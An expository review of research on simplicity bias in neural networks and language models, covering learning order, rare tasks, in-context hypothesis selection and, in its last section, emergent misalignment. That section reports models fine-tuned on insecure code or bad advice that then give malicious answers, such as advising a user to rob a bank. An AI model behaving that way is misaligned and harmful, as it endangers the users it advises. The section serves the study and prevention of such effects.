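In the water bird example, rule A could be "look for water" and rule B "look at the beak and feet". Rule C might also include a list of hundreds of individual locations and the birds people usually photographed at each. It predicts best of the three on the training photographs, but it fails in new places.

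Marty and colleagues conclude that more data can remove a spurious shortcut, as when rule B overtakes A, but that still more data can make a complicated and unreliable cue worth learning, as when C overtakes B. Between 360 and 12,500 examples, the learner uses B, the rule that also works outside the training data. Limiting the training data can therefore make a model more reliable if the best predictor in that data is both complex and spurious.

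The frequency of a pattern affects this calculation by changing the average saving per sentence. If rules A and B differ in only one sentence out of a thousand, that saving is a thousand times smaller, and B needs 360,000 sentences to be preferred over A. A simple rule for a rare situation can therefore take as much text to learn as a far more complex rule for a common one.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images rather than text, using networks with two hidden layers. Their semi-synthetic data combined real handwritten digits with artificial colors and markings, and the networks had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its color did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on color when they had few training images and on shape when they had more.

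Another version had wrong labels for 15% of the images, so shape alone could predict at most 85% of the labels. Color followed one of two opposite codes, and a column of pixels at the edge of the image showed which code applied. A network that memorized all 100 possible columns could combine them with color to predict every label, including the wrong ones. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the memorized columns at larger amounts. When the team varied the difficulty and reliability of the features, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

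Although the agreement is impressive, the prediction also comes from trained networks. To estimate how complex a rule is, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only one feature was informative, increasing the number of examples each time, and added up the extra loss before the networks mastered the feature. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each feature on its own predicts which one they use when several are available. It doesn't explain why networks learn some features faster than others. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually.

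Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes some complex rules easier for a model to learn, because the model already contains part of what those rules require, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the training text affects which solutions are simple for a model later, as well as the order in which it learns them.

### Common tasks and rare tasks

In the description-length account, any useful rule eventually saves more bits than it takes to describe, given enough data. This account ignores the limited size of a model. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model may never learn some rare tasks, however long it trains. They base part of this argument on the formulas that researchers fit to the losses of language models. In these formulas, one term shrinks with the amount of data and another shrinks only with the size of the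 model, so some loss due to limited size remains even with unlimited data. They note that the formulas may not hold when data is unlimited, and they use the argument mainly as motivation.

They analyze a linear network that has to learn many tasks at once. Each task consists of several features, some of which account for more of the answer than others. They prove that the best network with N hidden units keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

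utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose that 95% of the examples come from one task and 5% from another, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying frequency by strength gives the common task's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's main feature a utility of 0.05. A network with four units therefore uses all of them for the common task, including its finer details, and learns nothing about the rare one. A fifth unit would learn the rare task's main feature.

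This ranking comes from minimizing the average loss with limited capacity and doesn't require a separate preference for simple solutions. In simulations with 32 tasks, networks of different widths learned what the formula predicts, and training them ten times longer did not lower the loss. Huang and colleagues expect training to follow the same ranking as it moves from one saddle point to the next.

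Gradient descent also makes rare tasks harder to learn, because a rare example moves the weights toward its task and then the updates for common tasks move them back. For a single hidden unit shared by two tasks, Huang and colleagues calculate that early progress on the rare task is multiplied by e^(−2ηG) over G steps on the common one, where η is the step size. If η is 0.001, 88% of the progress remains after 64 steps, but only 8% remains after 1,280.

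A larger network suffers less from this because it can learn the common tasks almost completely. Their gradients then become weak and disturb the weights for the rare task much less. To test this explanation, the researchers delivered the rare examples in bursts, with longer gaps in some runs but the same overall frequency. Between bursts, narrow networks lost most of what they had learned from the rare examples, while wide ones kept it and built on it in later bursts.

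The team then trained language models with the OLMo architecture, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with two artificial tasks inserted. For each task, they picked 100 random tokens and assigned them the hidden numbers 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first has the lower number. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

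The researchers varied the frequency of task examples from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones and answered new pairs correctly, so they had learned the rules. At the same overall frequency, long gaps between examples made learning worse, as in the small networks.

Huang and colleagues also measured whether ordinary text disturbed the neurons involved in the comparison task. They compared the direction in which the text's gradient moved those neurons' weights with the direction the task required, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-weight model and varied widely from batch to batch. In the 1-billion-weight model, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied much less. This fits the explanation, though the experiment covered one task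 in models far smaller than today's largest.

### Separating frequency from simplicity

The OLMo experiment changed how often the inserted tasks appeared but kept the tasks themselves the same, so it shows that frequency alone can determine whether a language model learns something. It doesn't show the effect of changing complexity at a fixed frequency. The researchers did not vary complexity systematically in the language models because they consider the complexity of a natural task hard to define.

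Frequency and simplicity are separate properties, and English has examples of every combination:

| | Frequent | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The" often follows "of" | "Faso" follows "Burkina" |
| Complex | A verb agrees with a subject many words earlier | The lines of a sonnet follow a meter and a rhyme scheme |

A model that learns the top left entry before the bottom right one could be responding to either simplicity or frequency. The informative comparisons are between simple, rare patterns and complex, frequent ones. Under the utility formula, the model could learn either kind first.

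In their linear networks, Huang and colleagues varied task complexity, measured as the number of features needed to cover 90% of a task's signal, from 2 to 12. Utility still predicted the loss on each task, but frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which the networks learned features. However, the most common task was always the simplest and the rarest was the most complex, as tends to happen in ordinary text. The experiment therefore did not directly test the formula's implication that a network can finish learning a rare, simple task before a common, complex one.

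Mészáros and colleagues' artificial language comes closer to holding frequency constant. Every string in it obeys both the ordering rule and the counting rule, so the model saw each rule equally often, yet it learned the ordering rule first. Frequency can't explain that result, but the ordering rule may have come first because it excludes more wrong strings.

The addition task shows that models don't always learn a rule with a short description first. Each answer is one of 100 tokens, so memorizing it takes about 6.6 bits, or 33,000 bits for all 5,000 training pairs. A program that adds the numbers needs only about 525 bits to store which number each token stands for, plus a short instruction. By that count, the program is shorter than the memorized answers once there are more than about 80 pairs. Yet the models that learned the addition rule showed grokking, meaning they fitted the training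 pairs long before they could answer new ones. This is probably because each memorized pair lowers the loss immediately, while a half-learned addition rule lowers it very little. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorizing rare examples even helps a model find the rule, because the model keeps them long enough to combine them.

### Equal shares of simple and complex sentences

A direct way to remove the effect of frequency is to train a model on equal numbers of simple and complex sentences. Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Density of Thought* and reported that their models favored the complex sentences. They concluded that language models have an intrinsic bias toward complex, information-dense text.

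The researchers measured complexity by dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of words in a sentence where each word depends grammatically on the one before. In "dogs bark", "dogs" depends on "bark", so the chain is short. Each nested relative clause makes it longer. They trained four models with 2 million to 50 million weights on artificial sentences with a 67-word vocabulary and depths from 2 to 8. One training set had equal shares of all seven depths. In another, depth 8 was four times as common as depth 2, and in a third the proportions were reversed.

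For each depth, they compared each trained model's share of probability with the true share. The KL divergence between the two sets of shares is zero if they match and grows as they differ more. They also report a signed bias, which is positive if a model leans toward complex sentences. The average depths in this table are calculated by assuming that the shares change in equal steps from one depth to the next and that the bias is a difference in average depth.

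| Training sentences | True average depth | Reported bias | Learned average depth | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.0 | +0.09 | 5.1 | 0.004 |
| More complex sentences | 5.8 | −0.50 | 5.3 | 0.041 |
| More simple sentences | 4.2 | +0.77 | 5.0 | 0.097 |

With equal shares of simple and complex sentences, all four models leaned toward complex ones, but only by about a tenth of a level on a scale from 2 to 8. Kalhan and colleagues put more weight on the two unequal mixes, where the models matched the complex-heavy proportions more than twice as closely as the simple-heavy ones. The paper treats this as evidence that the models resist simple text.

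In both lopsided cases in the table, the learned average moved toward the middle. The models trained mostly on complex sentences ended up with too few of them, which is the opposite of a preference for complexity. A model that gave every depth an equal share would have a KL divergence of about 0.09 from either set of lopsided proportions, almost exactly the result for the simple-heavy training. The models trained mostly on simple sentences therefore seem to have learned roughly equal shares instead of the true ones. The figures do show a lean toward complex sentences, but it is smaller than the pull toward the middle.

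Equal numbers of sentences also don't give a model equal amounts of training on each kind. A sentence of depth 8 needs at least eight words, while one of depth 2 can have two or three. The training loss is an average over tokens, so the deeper sentences probably contributed more to it. The results may therefore still reflect differences in frequency, measured in tokens rather than sentences. An experiment that balanced the number of tokens at each depth would help to settle this.

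The paper's evidence from real text is harder to interpret. Kalhan and colleagues sorted 3,204 Wikipedia sentences by depth and computed a score for each under ten pretrained models. Deep sentences scored higher than shallow ones, and the gap grew from 0.32 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.41 for Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. They conclude that deep sentences are up to 1.5 times as likely as shallow ones under these models. But the paper defines the score as the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher for less likely text. By that definition, deep sentences are less likely per token than shallow ones. Either the definition or the interpretation has the wrong sign, so these figures can't support the claim as they stand.

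Even if the lean toward complex sentences holds up, it doesn't contradict the findings about the order of learning. Belrose and colleagues and Rende and colleagues tracked which patterns a model learns first, whereas Kalhan and colleagues measured which kinds of sentences a trained model assigns high probability. A deep sentence also doesn't necessarily require a complex rule, because a grammar that allows one clause inside another can produce a sentence of depth 8 by reusing the same few rules. The result would conflict with the other findings if the models had learned the patterns specific to deep sentences before those of shallow ones, and testing that would require measurements during training.

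## How models choose among hypotheses that fit a prompt

A trained model can prefer a simple hypothesis about its prompt even if nothing in its training penalized complex ones. This preference can follow from probability theory alone, because a flexible hypothesis has to spread its probability over more possible data.

Suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten flips. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which gives every sequence of ten flips a probability of 1/1024. Another is that the coin has an unknown bias p, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with h heads is then an average over all the possible biases:

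∫ p^h (1 − p)^(10−h) dp = h! (10 − h)! / 11!

| Heads in ten flips | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | Fair, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | Fair, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | Unknown bias, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | Unknown bias, by 93 to 1 |

The unknown-bias hypothesis includes the fair coin as a special case, but it assigns a lower probability to fair-looking flips than the fair-coin hypothesis does. It treats all eleven possible numbers of heads as equally likely, so five heads has a probability of only 1/11, which is divided among 252 sequences. *It's all in your head* (2026) cites work from the early 1990s by David MacKay, and by Jefferys and Berger, on this "automatic" Occam's razor.

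A Bayesian learner multiplies these odds by its prior odds, which reflect how common it thinks each kind of coin is. It then averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one hypothesis. If both kinds of coin are equally common, the probability that the coin is fair is 56% after seven heads in ten flips. The chance that the next flip is heads is 50% for the fair coin and 67% for the coin of unknown bias, so the averaged prediction is 57%.

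Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, point out that this kind of average has the lowest expected training loss of any predictor, provided its prior matches the training data. Training a transformer on sequences from both kinds of coin therefore pushes it toward the average, even though the loss function has no term for complexity.

### Transformers trained on simple and complex tasks

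Deora and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-style transformers on random Markov chains. In half the chains, the next symbol depended on the previous symbol (order 1), and in the other half it depended on the previous three (order 3). Every sequence came from a new chain, so the models had to estimate the chain from the prompt. The researchers compared the models' predictions with two counts from the prompt: how often each symbol had followed the latest symbol, and how often it had followed the latest three. With sequences of 300 symbols, the predictions came to match the one-symbol count for order-1 chains and the three-symbol count for order-3 chains.

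To explain this, they approximate the probability of a long prompt X under chains of order s as

log p(X | s) ≈ (best fit of an order-s chain to X) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T

where V is the number of different symbols and T is the length of the prompt. V^s (V − 1) is the number of free probabilities in the chain, and each one costs ½ log T. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. On data from an order-1 chain, both orders fit about equally well and the penalty decides. On data from an order-3 chain, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with log T. The unknown coin has one free probability, so its penalty grows slowly too. Fifty heads in 100 flips favor the fair coin by only 8 to 1.

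Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression, where the simple tasks used only the first half of the inputs. With 20 inputs and 15 examples, one rule based on the first ten inputs fits the examples exactly, and so do infinitely many rules based on all 20. The transformer's predictions approached those of the ten-input rule. They also found this preference in small random grammars, where the simple versions used only two of the four ways to start a string.

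They then varied the prompt length and the size of the model. Even on short prompts, where the one-symbol and three-symbol counts differ most, the model's predictions for order-1 chains stayed close to the one-symbol count. The smallest model, with vectors of 30 numbers, learned to handle order-1 chains but not order-3 chains. All the larger models learned both, and the largest learned fastest. LSTMs needed much more capacity than transformers to choose the right order.

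The preference did not extend to orders missing from the training data. On order-2 chains, the model's predictions were almost equally close to the two-symbol and three-symbol counts. If the model had a general preference for the simplest sufficient hypothesis, its predictions would have been closer to the two-symbol count.

### Comparison with exact Bayesian selection

Matching a count from the prompt is weaker evidence than matching the full Bayesian average. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) designed tasks where they could calculate that average exactly. Each prompt listed pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. In half the prompts, the second number in each pair was the first plus a fixed shift, wrapping around at 16. In the other half, a random one-to-one mapping determined the second number.

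There are 16 possible shifts but about 2 × 10^13 one-to-one mappings. Any single pair fits some shift, so one pair favors neither hypothesis. A second pair with the same shift favors the shift hypothesis by 15 to 1, and a third raises this to 210 to 1. A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to choose between the two hypotheses. The uncertainty of its predictions differed by an average of 0.12 bits from that of exact Bayesian predictions. On another task, where the mapping was always its own inverse (if 3 goes to 7, then 7 goes to 3), the difference was 0.01 bits.

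The model could also choose between these self-reversing mappings and mappings made of three-step cycles, though neither kind is a special case of the other. So the model can compare how well different kinds of hypothesis explain the prompt, rather than defaulting to the most restricted kind.

But models failed the shift task completely when the researchers replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, even though each prompt began with a key to the symbols' order. Models with up to 316 million weights also failed. Models could still do the self-reversing task, because it only requires noticing that the same two symbols appear in both orders. A transformer may fail to choose a hypothesis that is simple to state because it can't do the necessary calculation in the prompt's notation.

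### Changing the training mixture

The preference for simpler rules disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains. Given a prompt from an order-1 chain, these models still relied on the three-symbol count. Models trained only on regression tasks that used all the inputs also failed to find the simpler rule. Since the architecture was the same, the preference in the earlier experiments must have depended on training on both simple and complex tasks.

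Feder and Urbanke used coin flips to measure the effect of the training mixture. They trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. Then they gave both models the same new sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, which matches the transformers' result well within the statistical error. So the transformers had learned the priors implied by their training data almost exactly.

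This makes the in-context preference a learned prior, but the prior doesn't have to favor simple tasks. If simple and complex tasks were equally common in training, the simple hypothesis's narrower predictions would be enough to favor it. If simple tasks were very rare, the model would just need more examples before choosing the simple hypothesis. For instance, if one training sequence in 1,000 used a shift in Dalal and colleagues' task, the odds would be 67 to 1 against a shift after two matching pairs and 2.7 to 1 in favor after four. If the prior excluded shifts altogether, no number of examples would lead the model to choose one.

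Deora and colleagues also varied the share of order-1 chains in training from 10% to 90%. The models learned to handle order-1 chains even when these were rare. When order-1 chains were common, the models took longer to learn order-3 chains and tended to treat them as order-1. The likely cause is that the models had not yet learned to use the three-symbol count. A Bayesian prior can't easily explain the failure, because a 90% share amounts to only about 3 bits of evidence in favor of order 1, which a prompt of several hundred symbols should outweigh. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 examples per step, reduced the problem. The training mixture therefore affects which hypotheses a model learns to use, as well as the odds it gives them.

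### Simple strategies early in training

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied cases where transformers first learn a simpler predictor that does worse on the training mixture than the best predictor would. If training always taught a model the best predictor for its mixture, complexity would matter only through the Bayesian average.

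One of their tasks uses a fixed set of D training urns, each with different proportions of colored balls. Each prompt is a series of draws from one urn. A memorizing predictor stores the proportions of all D urns and infers which one the draws come from. A generalizing predictor allows for any proportions and estimates them from the draws. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training urns, but it predicts poorly for new urns, and its description is longer because it must include every training urn.

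When D was moderate, transformers behaved like the generalizing predictor early in training and like the memorizing one later. The same happened in linear regression and in a classification task. Wurgaft and colleagues model the change as

log odds of memorizing = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data that each requires. The researchers fit the other three numbers, α, β and γ, to the transformers' predictions.

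Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the model generalizes. The loss term grows with N and eventually exceeds the complexity term, so the model switches to memorizing. Because the loss term grows more slowly than N, adding urns delays the switch disproportionately. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before the switch, even with no change in ΔL.

The three fitted numbers were enough to predict the transformers' outputs closely across 11 training runs in each setting. The average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, and the rank correlation for the urns was also 0.97. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β (a weaker penalty on complexity) and memorized more.

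The close fit is good evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity, but the formula assumes a preference for simplicity without explaining where that preference comes from. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that program length may be a poor guide to what is hard for a transformer to implement. The experiments used tasks where two predictors account for nearly all of the behavior, so it is unclear how well the formula would work with many candidate predictors.

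The training mixture does not fully explain these results. The memorizing predictor performs best on the mixture, yet the transformers generalized first. So a model's prior over the tasks in a prompt can come from its training data, while a separate preference for simplicity influences how closely the model follows that data at a given point in training.

### Tests on pretrained language models

Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 prompts containing strings of five to seven bits. The examples in each prompt fit two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three chosen bits. Each prompt ended with a string on which the rules disagreed, and GPT-4's answers generally followed the first-bit rule. This is consistent with a preference for the simpler function, but the simple rule always used the first bit, so GPT-4 may just favor that position. The researchers could have checked this by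 using a different bit in some prompts.

They also wanted to confirm that GPT-4 could learn the majority rule when the examples required it, so they used only examples where the majority differed from the first bit. But a label has only two possible values, so "reverse the first bit" also explains every example and gives the same answer for the final string. GPT-4's success therefore doesn't show that it had learned the majority rule, because it could have reversed the first bit, which is almost as simple as copying it.

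*Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025) tested a wider range of concepts. Each prompt introduced the made-up word "bnik" through 20 examples, half of them positive. In one example, there might be 72 chairs, of which Bob owns 9, so Bob owns "bnik" of the chairs. The word could mean "less than half", "between 5 and 10" or something more complicated. Wang defined a concept's complexity as the number of operators in its shortest formula. "Between 5 and 10" has a complexity of 3, because it needs two comparisons and an "and".

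As complexity rose from 1 to 5, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. All four models compared showed the same trend. However, each correlation is based on only five averages, and the one for Qwen2 72B is not quite statistically significant.

Wang interprets this as a simplicity bias like the one psychologists find in people. The results show that concepts with short formulas are easier to learn from a prompt, but not which concept a model chooses when a simple and a complex one both fit the examples, which Deora and colleagues tested. Short formulas such as "more than 5" are also common in ordinary text, so familiarity could account for part of the trend. Formula length isn't the only factor, either. In another experiment in the thesis, the language model K2-65B learned "more than" a given fraction better than "less than" at every stage of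 training that Wang tested, although their formulas are equally long.

### Stating the simplest explanation

Models do worse when they have to write an explanation. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave language models facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy.

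A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This answer counts as correct under "weak accuracy", which only requires that the hypotheses explain every observation. It fails under "strong accuracy", which requires the simplest set. Sun and Saparov also score the quality of each answer:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

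A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proof of an observation. The single hypothesis about dalpists has three uses, while each narrower one has one, so the longer answer scores 1/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In a check with 100 questions, the highest-scoring explanation matched the human judges' preference 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a baseline based on length and 33% for chance.

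All the models exceeded 80% on both kinds of accuracy when the problem had one level of categories and one missing hypothesis. With several missing hypotheses, adding a second level lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. At four levels, the problems averaged 47 background facts, 20 observations and between six and seven hypotheses to find. The models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but they very rarely found the simplest set of hypotheses.

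Many of the wrong answers on large problems didn't explain the observations, so they don't show whether a model prefers simpler hypotheses. The results for o3 and GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, are stronger evidence. Both did better than Llama 3 70B, and their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on smaller problems, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the problems grew. So even when these models could find an adequate explanation, they often failed to give the simplest one. Common errors included adding unnecessary hypotheses and repeating an observation as its own explanation.

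Among the remedies Sun and Saparov tried, eight worked examples improved strong accuracy on the larger problems if the examples were equally large, but simple examples made little difference. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3 4B, on similar problems raised its strong accuracy by 11 percentage points on problems with one level but by only 1.5 points on those with four. The study's sample prompts include an instruction to give hypotheses that explain all the observations but no instruction to give as few as possible, whereas the instructions for the human judges did mention conciseness. Some of the long answers may therefore be due to unclear prompts.

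### Predicting and explaining

These findings may be compatible because predicting the next item and stating a hypothesis are different tasks. A Bayesian predictor averages over hypotheses without having to identify any of them. After seven heads in ten flips, its prediction of 57% is an average that matches neither hypothesis. To write down the simplest explanation, a model has to search through many combinations of statements and compare their lengths. Predicting the next item well doesn't guarantee that it can do this.

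This account is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. The transformers that came close to the Bayesian average had trained on huge numbers of sequences from the same few families that appeared in the test. General-purpose language models had no such training on invented categories, and they had far more hypotheses to consider. Dalal and colleagues also tested large commercial models on their prediction tasks. These models leaned toward the right kind of hypothesis, but the error in their probabilities was about 55 times that of the small specialized transformer. The researchers treat this figure as rough because they had only limited access to the probabilities. Still, the commercial models were less accurate even when they only had to predict, which suggests that lack of specific training explains part of the gap.

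The studies also measure simplicity differently. Deora and colleagues count the free parameters in a family of hypotheses, while Sun and Saparov reward explanations that reuse a few statements. To test prediction and explanation on the same problem, researchers could give a model the observations about Amy, Pamela and Jerry, ask whether a new gergit is likely to be rainy, and separately ask it to explain the observations. If the model predicted that the gergit is rainy but listed the three narrow hypotheses, its difficulty would be in stating the general rule. If it also failed to make that prediction, it probably never inferred the rule.

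## Why fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behavior broadly

Fine-tuning data, like a prompt, can fit more than one rule. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on thousands of medical questions with harmful answers. The model could learn to give harmful answers only to medical questions, or to questions of any kind. Both rules fit the data equally well because the data contain only medical questions, yet models often learn something close to the general one.

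Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues reported such answers about 20% of the time for GPT-4o, 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 5% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026).

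Most studies use the same test. The model answers open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excludes gibberish.

Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models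 on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on harmless advice. Even at the highest rate, most answers were not misaligned, so the models acquired a general tendency rather than a strict rule.

### Forcing the narrow solution

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined whether a model could learn the narrow rule instead. They added a penalty for diverging from the original model, known as KL regularization. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, write the loss with such a penalty as

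L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. If it is computed on questions outside the task, a model that misbehaves everywhere pays the penalty and a model that misbehaves only within the task does not.

According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the results, the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one and is more stable. The training penalty suppresses general misalignment, but a little further training without it brings the misalignment back.

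An invented model with two weights shows why a smaller change matters. Let g be the strength of a general tendency to do harm and n the strength of a purely medical one. Suppose the harmfulness of medical answers is 2g + n, the harmfulness of all other answers depends only on g, and the training data call for medical answers with a harmfulness of 1. The loss is then

½(1 − 2g − n)²

The model can fit the data with the general weight g = 0.5 alone or with the narrow weight n = 1 alone, so the general solution needs half the change. Starting from zero, gradient descent increases g twice as fast as n and stops at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2. The general tendency then supplies 80% of the harmfulness in medical answers, although the loss function doesn't favor either weight.

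Adding a penalty of ½λg² for harmful answers to other questions changes the best solution to g = 0 and n = 1, however small λ is. If the penalty is removed early, at n = 0.9, and training continues, g again supplies 80% of the remaining change. Here g grows only slightly because little error remains. A language model never fits its data perfectly, so the pressure toward the general solution lasts longer.

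"Stable" here means that small disturbances to the weights do little damage, not that general misalignment is hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cautions that such reversals can depend on superficial features of the data. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in answer length largely explained this. With the lengths matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

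### Is the cheaper solution simpler?

By description length, the general rule has an obvious advantage, since it doesn't need the condition "only for medical questions". The size of the weight change can also be expressed in bits. Suppose the receiver already has the original model, and the sender uses a code based on a bell curve with standard deviation σ around each original weight. A change Δ then adds

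‖Δ‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

to the message, so a change half as large costs a quarter as many bits. Stability saves more bits, because weights that tolerate small errors can be stated less precisely. The general solution is therefore simpler in this sense, but only relative to the original model. The calculation doesn't imply that it would be simple for a network with random weights.

Broad harmfulness also seems simpler than narrow harmfulness when measured by average sensitivity, because only a narrowly harmful model has to change its behavior with the topic. This resembles Hahn and Rofin's link between sensitive functions and fragile weights, though their theorem is about bit strings and doesn't cover this case.

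Rank gives a more direct test. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a product of two thin matrices. The width of the thin matrices limits the rank of the change. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at several ranks:

| Rank of the change | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
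| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

When they trained all the weights without a limit on rank, general misalignment was only 0.3%. They propose that a low-rank change has too little capacity for a separate insecure-coding skill, so training uses a general tendency that already produces some insecure code. This fits the idea that the general solution needs fewer effective units.

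Other results from the same study limit that conclusion. Smaller models in the same family, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed little general misalignment at any rank. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the 32-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time, even when all its weights were free to change. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the low-rank part of that change, only some of the misalignment remained, so the general solution for medical advice was evidently not low-rank.

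They also tested the size of the change separately, by penalizing the squared distance from the original weights. If size alone determined which solution the model learned, a stronger penalty should favor the general one. When they trained all the weights on insecure code, general misalignment never exceeded about 1%, roughly the rate after training on good medical advice. The share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero as the penalty increased. They did only one training run per setting, and the strongest penalty may have blocked both solutions, but the results don't support the view that the model learns the general solution just because it is closer to the original weights.

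### What pretraining supplies

The general solution might require only a small change to the model because pretraining has already produced most of what it needs. A model trained on many stories about villains needs some internal representation of villainous behavior to predict the villains' words. Fine-tuning could then strengthen this representation instead of building a new skill.

Wang and colleagues looked for such representations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text, then compared how active the components were before and after fine-tuning. One component, which they call a "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the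 fine-tuned models.

Two other experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the tendency exists before fine-tuning. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned in much the same way, so the effect isn't simply a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, even though it only scores the model's answers and gives it no examples to imitate. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

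Drake and Eberstadt found a related direction in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B before the model had any instruction training. The direction separated misaligned from aligned answers with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also extracted a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction.

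They then measured how the training loss changed as they pushed the instruction-tuned model's activity along the misalignment direction. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52 along this direction and about zero along a random one, so moving toward misalignment lowered the loss. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit was unrelated to security flaws. After training all the weights, the slope on insecure code was almost zero, which is consistent with the model having learned a separate skill.

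A single direction can't be the whole explanation. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, general misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Steering in random directions didn't raise the rate. They attribute the rise to the optimizer compensating for the steering.

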